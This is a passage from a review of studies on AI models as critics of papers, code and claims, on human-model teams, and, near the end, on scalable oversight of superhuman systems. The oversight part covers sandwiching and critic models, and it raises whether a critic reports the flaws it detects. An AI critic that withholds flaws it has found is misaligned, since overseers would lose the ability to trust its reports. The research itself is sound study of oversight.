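| | New items | Items a person also raised |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 81.8% | 84.4% |
| Highly significant, if correct | 57.6% | 63.5% |
| Passed all three tests | 48.1% | 54.8% |

Most of a model's new points are therefore not false alarms, though they are somewhat less important on average. A model wrote 4.2 items per paper, of which about 1.1 were new and about 0.5 were both new and good. An editor who added one model to three referees could expect roughly one extra good criticism for every two papers.

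### Why pair rates and coverage differ

Only 3.4% of pairs of items by different people match, while a second referee covers 25.8% of the first one's items, because the two rates have different denominators. Suppose two people write eight items each and have two in common. Two of the 8 × 8 = 64 possible pairs match, but each person has covered a quarter of the other's list.

| Hypothetical critics | Items each | Shared criticisms | Pair rate | Coverage |
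|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 8 | 2 | 2/64 = 3.1% | 2/8 = 25% |
| Two people with shorter lists | 4 | 1 | 1/16 = 6.3% | 1/4 = 25% |
| Two models | 4 | 3 | 3/16 = 18.8% | 3/4 = 75% |

When each shared criticism appears once in each list,

pair rate = coverage ÷ number of items in the other list

Halving the lists therefore doubles the pair rate even if the critics agree no more than before. The referees in the study averaged 8.8 items and the models 4.2, so list length alone would make the models' pair rate about twice the referees'. The actual gap is about sixfold, which leaves a factor of roughly three for real similarity. Some of this may come from the limit of five items per model review. Critics who can list only their main concerns probably agree more often than critics who also list small ones, and nobody asked the referees to choose their top five.

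When two items were about the same part of a paper, they made the same criticism 51% of the time if they came from two models, 29% if they came from two people, and 26% if they came from a person and a model. This comparison doesn't depend on the length of the lists. Models therefore agree with each other unusually often on what is wrong with a passage, as well as on which passages to discuss.

Two items from different models' reviews were also more likely to match than two items from the same model's review (20.9% against 13.5%). The few items in each model's review seem to cover different problems, many of which also appear in other models' reviews.

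Deciding whether two criticisms match still takes judgement. All three models criticised a paper on simulating atoms, which claimed its method needed a thousandth of the training data a rival had used (133 structures instead of 133,500). Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro objected that the paper had not compared the methods on equal amounts of data. GPT-5.2 objected that some test structures might be near-duplicates of the training ones. Kim and colleagues call the underlying concern identical, but an author could fix either problem without fixing the other.

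### What models get wrong

The scientists also commented on the reviews, and 392 of their comments described a concrete weakness or strength of the models. Du et al. (2024) collected similar material earlier for ReviewCritique, a dataset in which experts labelled the deficient passages in human and model-written reviews of language-processing papers and explained what was wrong. The models that wrote those reviews are long outdated.

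The most common complaint, made in 54 comments, was that a model didn't know what is normal in a field. Reviewing a paper on farming and biodiversity, Claude Opus 4.5 objected to global projections based on statistical models whose main variables explained only 5% to 36% of the variation. The expert replied, "I think the AI does not understand how hard ecology is!", and called 36% impressive. That is fair for the upper end of the range, but the expert didn't address the 5%, which might still be a poor basis for a global projection.

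Another 46 comments said that the models demanded too much. One paper used maps of gene activity in healthy brains to explain changes in patients' brains. Claude pointed out that illness may alter gene activity. The expert agreed, but thought the criticism unhelpful because the authors could do nothing about it. According to Kim and colleagues, no comparable maps of patients' brains exist. A referee who knew this would probably only ask the authors to mention the limitation.

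In 37 comments, the scientists complained that a model had said something was missing when it was in the paper. Claude criticised a study of future air pollution in China for not correcting a known bias in climate models, which underestimate fine particles, but the paper described the correction in several lines, with an equation. Kim and colleagues blame the models' limited memory, since an agent that has read too many files has to summarise them and loses details. They did not test this, and some cases seem to have another cause. Gemini 3.0 Pro claimed that a brain-imaging paper did not describe its imaging methods, apparently because that part had no heading.

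A reader has to handle these three faults differently. Anyone can search the paper for a supposedly missing passage, but only someone who knows the field can tell that a demand is unreasonable. Authors usually know the field well enough to do this, but an editor from a neighbouring field may not.

The abstract describes 16 recurring weaknesses that "humans do not share", but the study offers little evidence for this contrast. The researchers sorted the comments about models but did not draw up a matching list of human faults. Human referees surely also ask for unrealistic experiments and overlook passages. The comment counts reflect what the scientists chose to mention, which may differ from how often each fault occurred.

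### What models check and people skip

In the largest group of positive comments, 45 in all, experts praised the models' attention to statistics and method, including checks on whether data points were independent and whether a method had been tested on data not used to develop it. In a genetics paper, for example, GPT-5.2 noticed that the authors had validated their software on samples from the same group they had used to train it. The expert called the point valid but said it was partly offset by tests on other organisms, which the model had not considered.

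Another 28 comments praised the models for reading the submitted code. Reviewing a physics paper, GPT-5.2 compared its main equation with its algorithm and the authors' program, and showed that a reader could not tell which of two versions of the method the authors had used. No other reviewer had checked this. The expert was impressed, and said that reading code regularly would take too much time.

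Referees could do such checks but often don't, because they are unpaid and busy. A journal could presumably get some of the same points by paying a statistician or a programmer. The models' advantage here is mostly that they cost little to run, which is a good practical reason to use them but weak evidence that they find problems experts cannot.

### Framing, details and appendices

Larger studies of machine learning conferences suggest that people are more likely than models to question a paper's basic idea. Yang, Thelwall and He (2026), in *Beyond Human-Likeness*, compared 46,748 human reviews of 11,560 submissions to ICLR 2025 with reviews by Gemma3-27B, a fairly small open model. They split the reviews into individual weaknesses and questions, which Gemma then classified.

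| | People | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses about concepts, contribution or significance | 45.1% | 37.9% |
| Depth of argument (scale of 1 to 5) | 1.58 | 1.75 |

More of Gemma's questions asked how or why something worked, and more of them connected several parts of the paper. The people's questions more often pointed to a specific improvement.

The researchers then prompted Gemma to consider what expert reviewers care about, such as the importance of the problem and whether the evidence supports the claims. On 600 papers, this prompt seems to have changed how Gemma argued more than what it criticised. The depth of argument rose from 1.77 to 2.96, far above the human level, while the share of weaknesses about the bigger issues rose only from 37.7% to 40.6%. The share of questions that guided a revision fell from 36.4% to 30.7%.

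Gemma's lead in depth of argument is somewhat suspect because Gemma also did the classifying. Its labels for whether a weakness came with reasoning agreed with a human check only 65% of the time (kappa of 0.31), the worst result of the six measures checked. Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis with another open model, Qwen3-32B, and most of the differences kept the same direction.

Newer and stronger models have a related bias towards the appendix, where authors put extra experiments and technical details. Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026), in *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, had two OpenAI models (GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5) review 800 papers with long appendices, then name the section each of their criticisms came from. For comparison, they had GPT-6.1 Sol match the criticisms in human reviews from ICLR 2021 to 2024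 to sections of the papers.

| Where the criticism came from | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix, alone or with the main text | 8.4% | 62.0% |
| Appendix alone | 4.4% | 14.2% |

Nearly half of all the models' criticisms involved both the main text and the appendix, so the 62% doesn't mean that the models mostly ignored the main text. For example, a setting in the appendix might contradict an equation in the main text, which can be a serious error. The people and models also reviewed different papers from different years, and papers needed an appendix of only ten pages to be included in the human sample, compared with fifteen for the models. Differences between the papers may therefore explain some of the gap.

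Even so, such a large difference is hard to explain by the papers alone, and seems recent. Less than 30% of GPT-5's criticisms of papers from the same conferences came from appendix material. The newer models also rarely criticised the opening pages, where authors explain why their problem matters, while people often did. This agrees with the finding on Gemma, although the models and methods were quite different.

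Ghosh and colleagues did not check whether the criticisms were correct or important, so their results don't show that models focus on trivial problems. In the *Nature* study, scientists rated the models' correct points as more significant than those of the best referees, even though the models also read supplementary files and code. Reading everything probably leads models to find real contradictions, but also to request another significance test for a minor experiment. An author would want to know about a contradiction anywhere in the paper, but an editor deciding whether to publish may care more about whether the main idea is sound.

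Human reviews are starting to look more like the models' reviews. In human ICLR reviews, the share of criticisms that involved appendix material rose from 6.1% for reviews written in 2024 to 11.3% in 2025 and 27.6% in 2026. The most likely explanation is that reviewers have been using models, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. Researchers who want to know what people notice without a model's help may therefore have to rely on older reviews, as Ghosh and colleagues did.

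### Why three models are worth less than three reviewers

Experts can read the same paper carefully and still list different weaknesses. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), three experts and four models answered the same questions about each of 24 papers on whether a virus might cause breast cancer. The experts' written answers overlapped least on the questions about a study's limitations and the key features of its method. The experts rarely contradicted one another on these questions but wrote about different aspects, so their combined answer was more complete than any one expert's.

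The models' answers overlapped significantly more with each other than the experts' did. This result covers all the written answers, including easy ones about why a paper was relevant, so it doesn't show how similar the models were on limitations alone. Two of the models came from Google and two from OpenAI, which may also have made their answers more alike. But on the questions about limitations and method, the models tended to leave out the same things, such as whether the sample was large enough.

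Across 75 written answers, GPT-5 added 62 pieces of information that the paper supported but no expert had mentioned, and it invented nothing. It left out 67 pieces of information that the experts had given, some of them irrelevant.

Kim and colleagues used their data to simulate review panels with different mixtures of people and models. They counted the good items, meaning those that passed all three tests, and how many of those only one panel member had raised. The last column of the table is a rough estimate, from their figures, of the number of different good points. It assumes that each shared point appeared in two or three items.

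| Panel | All items | Good items | Good items nobody else raised | Different good points (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 25.8 | 11.2 | 3.9 | 6.3–7.6 |
| Two people, one model | 21.4 | 9.9 | 3.9 | 5.9–6.9 |
| One person, two models | 17.1 | 8.7 | 3.5 | 5.2–6.1 |
| Three models | 12.7 | 7.5 | 1.8 | 3.7–4.7 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that two people and one model provide as much useful feedback as three people, with fewer weak items to read. Their count is 3.9 for both panels, but it leaves out every good point that two reviewers made, which would also help an author. Counting each of those points once gives the three people a small lead, though it is within the estimate's uncertainty. The simulation also seems to rely on the judge's uncorrected verdicts about individual items. Longer lists give the judge more chances to see a false match, so the simulation probably undercounts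 the all-human panel's unique points the most.

In the last row, the benefit of adding models shrinks quickly. One model contributes about 2.5 good items. Three models would contribute about 7.5 different items if they never overlapped, but the estimate is only 3.7 to 4.7. The second and third models together add about one or two items, fewer than the first model alone. The three models came from different companies, so choosing different suppliers is evidently not enough to get independent reviews.

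Some of the shortfall comes from the limit of five items per model, which held three models to 15 items in total. An editor who wants more points might do better to ask one model for a longer list than to add a second model. When Kim and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's limit to 15 items (see the previous section), it covered many more of the referees' good criticisms without becoming less precise. They did not test whether a second model with a limit of five would have added as much. Giving each model a different job, such as checking the statistics or questioning whether the problem matters, might also reduce the overlap, but the experiment with Gemma suggests that a prompt alone may not do much to change which problems a model criticises.

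## People working together with a model critic

An editor who has separate reviews from people and models can read them all. In other arrangements, a person who can see the model's output writes or revises a critique. McAleese and colleagues call this pair a human-machine team.

### Better than the person, or better than both

A team can do better than the person alone and still do worse than the model alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, speak of augmentation when the team beats the unassisted person, and of synergy when it beats both partners. They cite a study in which people saw a model's prediction before giving their own answer:

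| Task | Person alone | Model alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The model's help raised people's accuracy on the hotel reviews by 14 percentage points, but they would have been more accurate if they had copied every one of its predictions. On the bird task, people and the model together did better than either did alone.

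When the person has the final say, the team gains on the model each time the person corrects a wrong prediction, and loses each time the person overrules a right one. It therefore beats the model only if

share of wrong predictions corrected ÷ share of right predictions spoiled > model's accuracy ÷ (1 − model's accuracy)

If a model is 73% accurate, a person working with it will do better than the model alone only if the share of its wrong predictions they correct is more than about 2.7 times the share of its right predictions they change to wrong ones. Someone who changes 10% of the right predictions to wrong ones must correct more than 27% of the wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the model at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it, which would explain the result on birds.

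A meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 combines 370 results comparing teams of a person and a model with each working alone. On average, the teams did better than the person alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two partners by 0.23. When the person was the better partner, teams beat the person by 0.46 standard deviations. When the model was better, teams fell short of it by 0.54.

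Few of those experiments used generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative models, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier collection. Human-AI teams beat unassisted people by 0.53 standard deviations but fell 0.35 short of the person or the model working alone, whichever did better. Only 171 of the results, or about 9%, included a score for the model alone, so most of this research cannot show whether teams outperformed the model. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work.

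These averages cover very different tasks, so they are a poor guide to any particular one. In the 2024 analysis, teams did worse than the better partner when they chose between fixed options (−0.27). They did slightly better than that partner when they created something open-ended (+0.19), though that gain could be chance. Critiquing can involve either kind of task, since a person might write comments or might go through a model's list and keep or delete each one, which is mostly making decisions.

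### Eight suggestions from a model in 2022

Saunders and colleagues asked contractors to write as many different critiques of a short summary as they could. Half the contractors worked alone. The other half also saw eight critiques written by the model, minus any duplicates, sorted by the model's estimate of how helpful each was, and could click to adopt a critique and then edit it.

The model wrote some of the summaries, and a person wrote others honestly. The same person also wrote misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw meant to be hard to detect. Contractors worked with each of these three kinds both with and without help, which made six conditions. Six different contractors covered the conditions for each question, with no time limit.

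The misleading summaries provide the best test because the writer had recorded the hidden flaw. The writer also judged whether each critique was valid.

| On misleading summaries | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors found the hidden flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Valid and novel critiques per summary | 0.18 | 0.24 |

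The two percentages for the hidden flaw each have a standard error of 5 points, so the 18-point gap between them is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap in the last row is too small to conclude much from.

The share of valid critiques stayed steady, which suggests that contractors weren't simply accepting whatever the model proposed. But they also submitted more invalid critiques with the model's help, about 0.39 per summary compared with 0.23 without it, based on the figures in the table.

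Help also led contractors to criticise more of the model's own summaries (78%, compared with 54% without help) and to rate them lower (an average of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6). They took only slightly longer with help, mainly because they submitted more critiques. Most of the additional critiques were minor, but there were also more major and critical ones.

Contractors with help from the model edited only 15.3% of the model critiques they adopted. They adopted about as many critiques as unassisted contractors wrote in total, and their own total, including adopted critiques, was about 50% higher. So they must have written only about half as many critiques themselves as unassisted contractors did. Perhaps the model's critiques already covered their points, or perhaps they stopped looking sooner.

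This experiment shows augmentation, but it cannot show synergy because it had no condition with the model alone. If the eight suggestions mentioned the hidden flaw in 60% of cases, for example, then the contractors passed over a quarter of the correct warnings, and the raw list had a higher catch rate than the team. The raw list would presumably also have contained many more poor critiques.

### What contractors did with CriticGPT's comments

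In the CriticGPT study, contractors in the team condition opened a form that already contained the model's critique. They could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often edited them or added new ones.

People working with CriticGPT wrote much more comprehensive critiques than people working alone, on both planted and natural bugs. Their critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own, but contained fewer false alarms and nitpicks.

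This is to be expected, since the contractors mostly deleted the model's comments. Deleting a false alarm raises precision, but a team can catch more bugs than the model only if the person adds some, which the contractors seldom did.

As CriticGPT's critiques get longer, they become more thorough but less precise. McAleese and colleagues say that teams of people and CriticGPT moved beyond this Pareto curve, achieving combinations of thoroughness and precision that the model cannot reach by itself at any critique length.

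The hypothetical program with ten known errors from the start of the report can illustrate this. The model's long critique makes twelve points, seven of them valid. A person goes through it and deletes four of the five false alarms, plus one valid point by mistake. The developer could instead have set the model to write a shorter critique:

| Critique | Points | Valid points | Catch rate | Precision |
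|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, long | 12 | 7 | 70% | 58% |
| Model, short | 7 | 5 | 50% | 71% |
| Person editing the long critique | 7 | 6 | 60% | 86% |

The edited critique beats the model's short one on both measures. It catches fewer errors than the long one, so the person and model together did not find more errors than the model alone. The person improved the list by picking out the false points, which the model's own ranking did less well.

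Whether the teams' result counts as synergy depends on how much harm a false alarm does. McAleese and colleagues compared the teams with the curve on natural bugs, which people had already found and may therefore find easier to judge. An editor who could not tell real bugs from false ones would delete both at the same rate, leaving the critique no more precise than before.

### A model comments on 20,000 reviews

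At the 2025 ICLR conference, a language model commented on reviewers' draft reviews instead of on the papers. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the first large-scale use of language models to assist peer review.

The organisers randomly divided the submissions into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of a paper's reviews would receive feedback. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system read it along with the paper. It looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It was not supposed to suggest new criticisms.

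The system used five copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two drafted comments, a third merged them, a fourth removed inaccurate or nitpicking ones, and a fifth formatted the result. The feedback then had to pass automatic checks, including one that it did more than restate the review. Only the reviewer and the conference's programme chairs could see the feedback, and the reviewer could ignore it.

Random assignment put 22,467 reviews in the feedback group and 22,364 in the control group. In the feedback group, 18,946 reviews received feedback and 2,692 needed none according to the system. The other 829 received none because the feedback generated for them failed the checks.

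Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback and 9.4% of those in the control group. The comparison is not quite randomised, because the 26.6% excludes reviews that were selected for feedback but received none. If none of those were revised, the rate for all selected reviews would be 22.4%, so the feedback increased revision by at least 13 percentage points.

Some revisions improved the reviewer's question. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama. The system pointed out that the paper already reported Llama 2 results in a table, and the reviewer asked about Llama 3 on a particular dataset instead. In another case, the reviewer complained that the paper covered only one visual task. The system suggested two questions about extending the method to other tasks, and the reviewer pasted both into the review almost word for word. These questions gave the authors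 something more specific to answer but did not change the underlying criticism.

Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Thakkar and colleagues had chosen these from reviews whose writers had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the result applies to the reviewers who took the most advice. Revised reviews were 80 words longer on average, and the researchers may have liked the length. Nobody checked whether the criticisms had become more accurate.

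The feedback had small effects on the discussion that followed. Authors' replies were 6% longer and reviewers' answers 5.5% longer than in the control group. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

The trial is good evidence that a model can get some reviewers to write clearer reviews, at a cost of about 50 cents each. It provides no evidence that a reviewer and a model together do better than either alone, because no model reviewed the papers alone. It also doesn't show whether a model's help leads reviewers to find more errors, since the system was designed not to point out new ones.

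### Three ways to combine critics

A person can start from the model's critique, write their own independently so that someone can merge the two, or review only the cases where the model is likely to be wrong.

Starting from a model's review saves typing, but it may also determine where people look. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers wrote 72 reviews of short programs with planted problems. They wrote some reviews unaided, started others from a GPT-4 review, and started the rest from a review that mentioned every planted problem. The researchers had written this last kind of review themselves but presented it as automatic.

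The developers kept 89% of the problems that GPT-4 had reported. Those who started from either supplied review mostly commented on the same places in the code, while those who worked unaided commented on widely varying places. Starting from GPT-4's review led developers to report more low-severity problems but no more high-severity ones. With about 24 reviews per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement.

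Even the complete review saved developers no time, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. They were also no more confident in their reviews.

Independent critiques avoid this influence. If a person catches 40% of the errors in a program and a model catches 70%, and their misses are independent, the merged critique will catch

1 − (0.6 × 0.3) = 82%

This figure would be lower if the person and the model tended to miss the same problems, as with panels of human reviewers. Someone still has to check the combined list for false alarms.

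Merging human and model critiques is most useful when they cover different problems. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, ChatGPT suggested only 10% of the improvements that human reviewers had suggested for the same code. A reviewer who started from ChatGPT's list would have had to find the other 90% without its help. The developers in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues tended not to look beyond the places listed.

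The ICLR organisers had reviewers write a full draft before seeing any feedback from the model. This keeps the reviewer's own ideas in the review and still lets the model improve it. A similar system could show reviewers possible new criticisms after they submit a draft, which would help them catch more problems as well as write more clearly, but the trial did not test this.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) used the third approach in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They had people and a model check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model. The checking model searched the web and gave a verdict 50 times for each sentence. Its final verdict was the most common one, and its confidence was the share of usable verdicts that agreed with it.

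The model was right about 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters. But there were 280 sentences on which its confidence was 62% or less. On these it was right only 60.5% of the time, while people were right 71.3% of the time. Letting people decide just these 280 sentences improved the total:

gain = 280/1,918 × (71.3% − 60.5%) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

Overall accuracy was 89.3%, higher than people or the model achieved alone. When people also saw the web pages and quotations that the model had found, accuracy reached 91.3%. But these people had often taken part in earlier rounds, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

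This is one of the clearest cases of synergy in work close to critique writing, and the participants were ordinary people online, not trained fact-checkers. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cutoff on the same sentences they used to measure its benefit, so the gain would probably be somewhat smaller on new sentences.

Routing uncertain cases to people is harder for critiques than for fact-checking. A fact-checking model gives a verdict on every sentence, and any of those verdicts can be marked as uncertain, but a critic model gives no verdict on a bug it misses, so there is nothing to send to a person. A developer could send people only the critic's low-confidence comments. That would remove false alarms with little human effort, but it would not recover missed bugs.

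### When people trust the model too much

People over-rely on a model when its wrong answers lead them to mistakes they would not have made alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested for this with 192 people who each answered four difficult questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could question a GPT-3.5 chatbot before settling on an answer. The researchers told them that the chatbot was usually but not always right, and chose the questions so that its direct answer was right on three of the four.

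Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards, but they would have been right 75% of the time if they had copied the chatbot's direct answers. They answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases (37.5%) in which its direct answer was wrong. Together with the published accuracy, this implies that they answered incorrectly on about 18% of the questions it had answered correctly. At that rate, they would have had to correct 54% of its wrong answers to match its accuracy.

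The 37.5% also slightly overstates the participants' performance. In 20 of the 72 cases, the chatbot gave the right answer during the conversation, although it had been wrong when the researchers asked it earlier. In 40 others, participants drew out contradictions or pieced together the answer from several replies.

Half the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when its direct answer was wrong but did not significantly improve their accuracy overall. In a second experiment, participants checked a model's answers with their own online research and became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones.

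Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Bowman et al. (2022) in which people working with a model had outscored both the people alone and the model alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model did worse. This suggests that some had succeeded by answering when they knew the answer and otherwise copying the model. If a person is certain of 20% of the answers and the model gets 70% right on every kind of question, this strategy gives an accuracy of 20% + 0.8 × 70% = 76%. The team beats the model without anyone detecting errors in the model's reasoning. This advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person knows.

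Which parts of a model's output people see affects how much they rely on it. Jain and colleagues showed different groups different parts of their fact-checking model's output for the 280 sentences on which it had low confidence. People who saw its reasoning and verdicts were right on about 85% of the sentences the model got right, compared with 71.3% for people without help. On the sentences it got wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

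Those who saw only the search results and quotations did better in the first case (79.3%) and no worse in the second (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help). A code critic could similarly show a failing test or the relevant manual page without saying that the code is wrong. This would suit bugs that a short test can expose, but it would be difficult for complaints about a whole program's design.

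### Whether the person still adds anything

In a later round of the same research, the raters had improved, and unassisted individuals judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. Sending raters the low-confidence sentences still helped, with an overall accuracy of 90.3%. But the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing raters the model's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

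Better models create the opposite difficulty, because a person who can overrule a very accurate model has few mistakes to correct and many right answers to spoil. Suppose that the person spoils just 2% of the right answers:

| Model's accuracy | Wrong answers the person must correct to match the model |
|---|---|
| 75% | 6% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 95% | 38% |
| 98% | 98% |

The more accurate a critic is, the larger the share of valid comments among those a person deletes. Suppose a person deletes half of a model's false comments and 5% of its valid ones. If 90% of the model's comments are valid, nearly half of the deleted comments will be valid. If only 58% are valid, the person will delete about seven false comments for every valid one.

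The contractors' main contribution to the CriticGPT teams was removing false alarms, which is probably worth less with the more precise critics available now. Pointing out errors the critic missed doesn't become harmful in the same way, although a better critic leaves fewer of them to find. In the study of *Nature* papers by Kim and colleagues, three newer models together still missed about two in five of the referees' good criticisms. But those referees wrote their reports without seeing the models' reviews, and it is unclear how many of the same points they would have made if they had started from a model's list.

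Dividing the work may help. *AutoAnalysis* found that teams in which people and models handled different parts of a task did better than other teams, relative to the stronger partner. This is only a correlation across experiments that also differed in many other ways. In peer review, dividing the work might mean that the model checks the statistics and code while the referee considers whether the question matters and whether the design can answer it.

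People might also stop looking for problems once a model does it for them. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) reports that the average number of human comments fell from 0.31 to 0.28 after a company introduced an AI reviewer. The drop was not statistically significant and varied between projects, so it is weak evidence either way. Comment counts also don't measure whether reviewers still read the code as carefully. A company could test that by planting bugs its AI reviewer is known to miss.

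## What beating people on checkable tasks shows about overseeing superhuman systems

In most of the comparisons so far, somebody could eventually establish whether a reported error was real. Developers also want critics for work where nobody can, because a future system might write programs or proofs that no person is able to follow. Saunders and colleagues described the plan in 2022: train a model on an assisting task that people can evaluate, then use it to help people evaluate harder tasks. The hopeful argument that this will work even for systems more capable than people has four premises:

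1. Where people can check errors, critic models catch more of them than people do.
2. Confirming a flaw is easier than finding it.
3. A critic's skill carries over to work that people cannot check.
4. The critic reports the flaws it detects.

Any of these could be true while the others are false, so they need separate tests.

### How good a critic has to be

CriticGPT beat OpenAI's contractors on planted bugs, though probably not the best specialists. The programs were short, and McAleese and colleagues say their test left out, among other things, multi-file projects and bugs that are spread over many lines and hard to locate or explain. In later benchmarks, agents searched whole projects, and the best agent found only about a fifth of the known bugs.

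The hopeful argument doesn't depend on models writing better critiques than people, because a critic only has to find errors that the person using it would miss. The 2022 critic model wrote worse critiques than people did, but contractors still found more flaws with its help.

Beating people on checkable tasks isn't enough to show that a critic can oversee a superhuman system. A critic might catch twice as many bugs as a programmer in ordinary code, but if the superhuman system makes kinds of mistakes that ordinary code doesn't contain, we would still know little about how well the critic catches them. It would be more useful to know how its catch rate changes as errors get harder for people to understand.

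### Confirming a flaw that a critic has pointed out

This function is supposed to return the median of a list, the middle value after sorting:

```python
def median(xs):
    return sorted(xs)[len(xs) // 2]
```

A critic could object that `median([1, 2, 3, 4])` returns 3 when it should return 2.5, the average of the two middle values. Anyone who can run that line can confirm the objection without trusting the critic, even if they could never have written the function.

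Suppose a critic objects to a trial of a blood pressure drug because the researchers adjusted their results for kidney function measured after treatment began. A layperson can read the methods section and confirm that they did. But this is a flaw only if the drug protects patients partly by protecting their kidneys, in which case the adjustment would hide some of the benefit. Only a specialist can judge that, and two specialists might disagree.

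Saunders and colleagues have some evidence on whether critiques are easier to judge than answers. Their contractors agreed about 75% of the time when comparing two summaries, and about as often when comparing two critiques. If critiques were much easier to judge, agreement on them should have been higher. But the contractors ranked critiques by helpfulness, which is partly a matter of taste, so they may have agreed more about whether each flaw was real.

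The same researchers also tested models on artificial tasks, but deliberately chose tasks whose critiques are easy to check, so the results can't settle the question. In one of them, 3-SAT, the goal is to assign true or false to each variable so that every clause in a long formula holds. Finding suitable values can be very hard, but a critic only has to name one clause that fails, and the reader can confirm this by looking up the values of its variables.

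For some questions, there may be no easier task to hand to an assistant. Saunders and colleagues give the example of how to solve climate change. Checking an answer may raise complicated economic questions, which may in turn depend on predictions about the climate.

Even when the parts are easier to judge than the whole, mistakes add up. If a critique rests on ten claims and a reader judges each correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, the reader has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of judging all ten correctly. This is a problem for bugs that involve distant parts of a program. A developer could train another critic to check the first one's critiques, an approach called recursive reward modelling. McAleese and colleagues call critiques its first step, but they don't know when a further step would be appropriate or whether critiques would work well for this purpose.

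Confirming flaws also only helps people reject bad work. To accept good work, they have to draw a conclusion from the critic's silence. Let *e* be the share of work with a serious error and *r* the critic's catch rate. If people correctly dismiss every false alarm, then

chance that work is sound when no flaw turns up = (1 − *e*) / (1 − *e* × *r*)

| Critic's catch rate (*r*) | Chance that the work is sound, if 30% has a serious error |
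|---|---|
| 80% | 92% |
| 40% | 80% |
| 10% | 72% |

If a critic catches only 10% of errors, then finding none should barely raise people's confidence that the work is correct above the 70% they could have assumed without the critic. The catch rate therefore matters a great deal on the hardest work, where nobody has a list of known errors to measure it with.

### Sandwiching

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a method, now known as sandwiching, for studying how people could oversee superhuman systems. Researchers choose a task on which a model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to reach the right answers with help from the model but not from the experts, and researchers then grade the results against the experts' answers. The non-experts represent humanity facing a superhuman system, when there would be no expert answers to check against.

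Bowman et al. (2022) ran an early experiment of this kind with multiple-choice questions. People working with a model did better than either did alone, though perhaps partly because they copied the model's answers. McAleese and colleagues cite the result as progress on scalable oversight.

A natural way to score such an experiment is

share of the gap closed = (assisted score − unassisted score) / (expert score − unassisted score)

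Suppose non-experts score 55% alone and 70% with the model's help, and experts score 90%. The help closes 15 of the 35 points, or 43% of the gap. But if the model alone scores 75%, the non-experts would have closed 57% of the gap by copying all its answers. A good result therefore requires assisted non-experts to outscore both the model alone and unassisted non-experts.

The score only makes sense while the experts are better than everyone they are marking. Suppose experts answer 80% of a set of very hard questions correctly, and their answers are used as the key. A team that got every question right would score 80%, while a team that gave the same answers as the experts, mistakes included, would score 100%. Something like this already happens on physics benchmarks, where a model's correct answers have been marked wrong because the key was faulty. PhD students could still work out who was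 right in those cases. If no expert could, nobody would be able to correct the key, and researchers would not know that the better team had received the lower score.

Sandwiching can therefore show that a method helps non-experts catch up with experts. To conclude that it would also help experts oversee a system more capable than they are, we have to assume that the two situations are similar. This is plausible if a critic mostly helps by saving time or pointing to evidence that people can understand, but less so if people need the knowledge they lack to understand the critique.

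### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

Mathematicians now face a real case of work that is very hard to check. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts largely written by an unreleased model. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

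Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results OpenAI published have a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Someone has to check the others by following the argument. OpenAI warned that some of these results might contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing 722. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs in some and clarifying assumptions or updating a citation in others. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that such repairs are normal in research at the frontier of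 mathematics.

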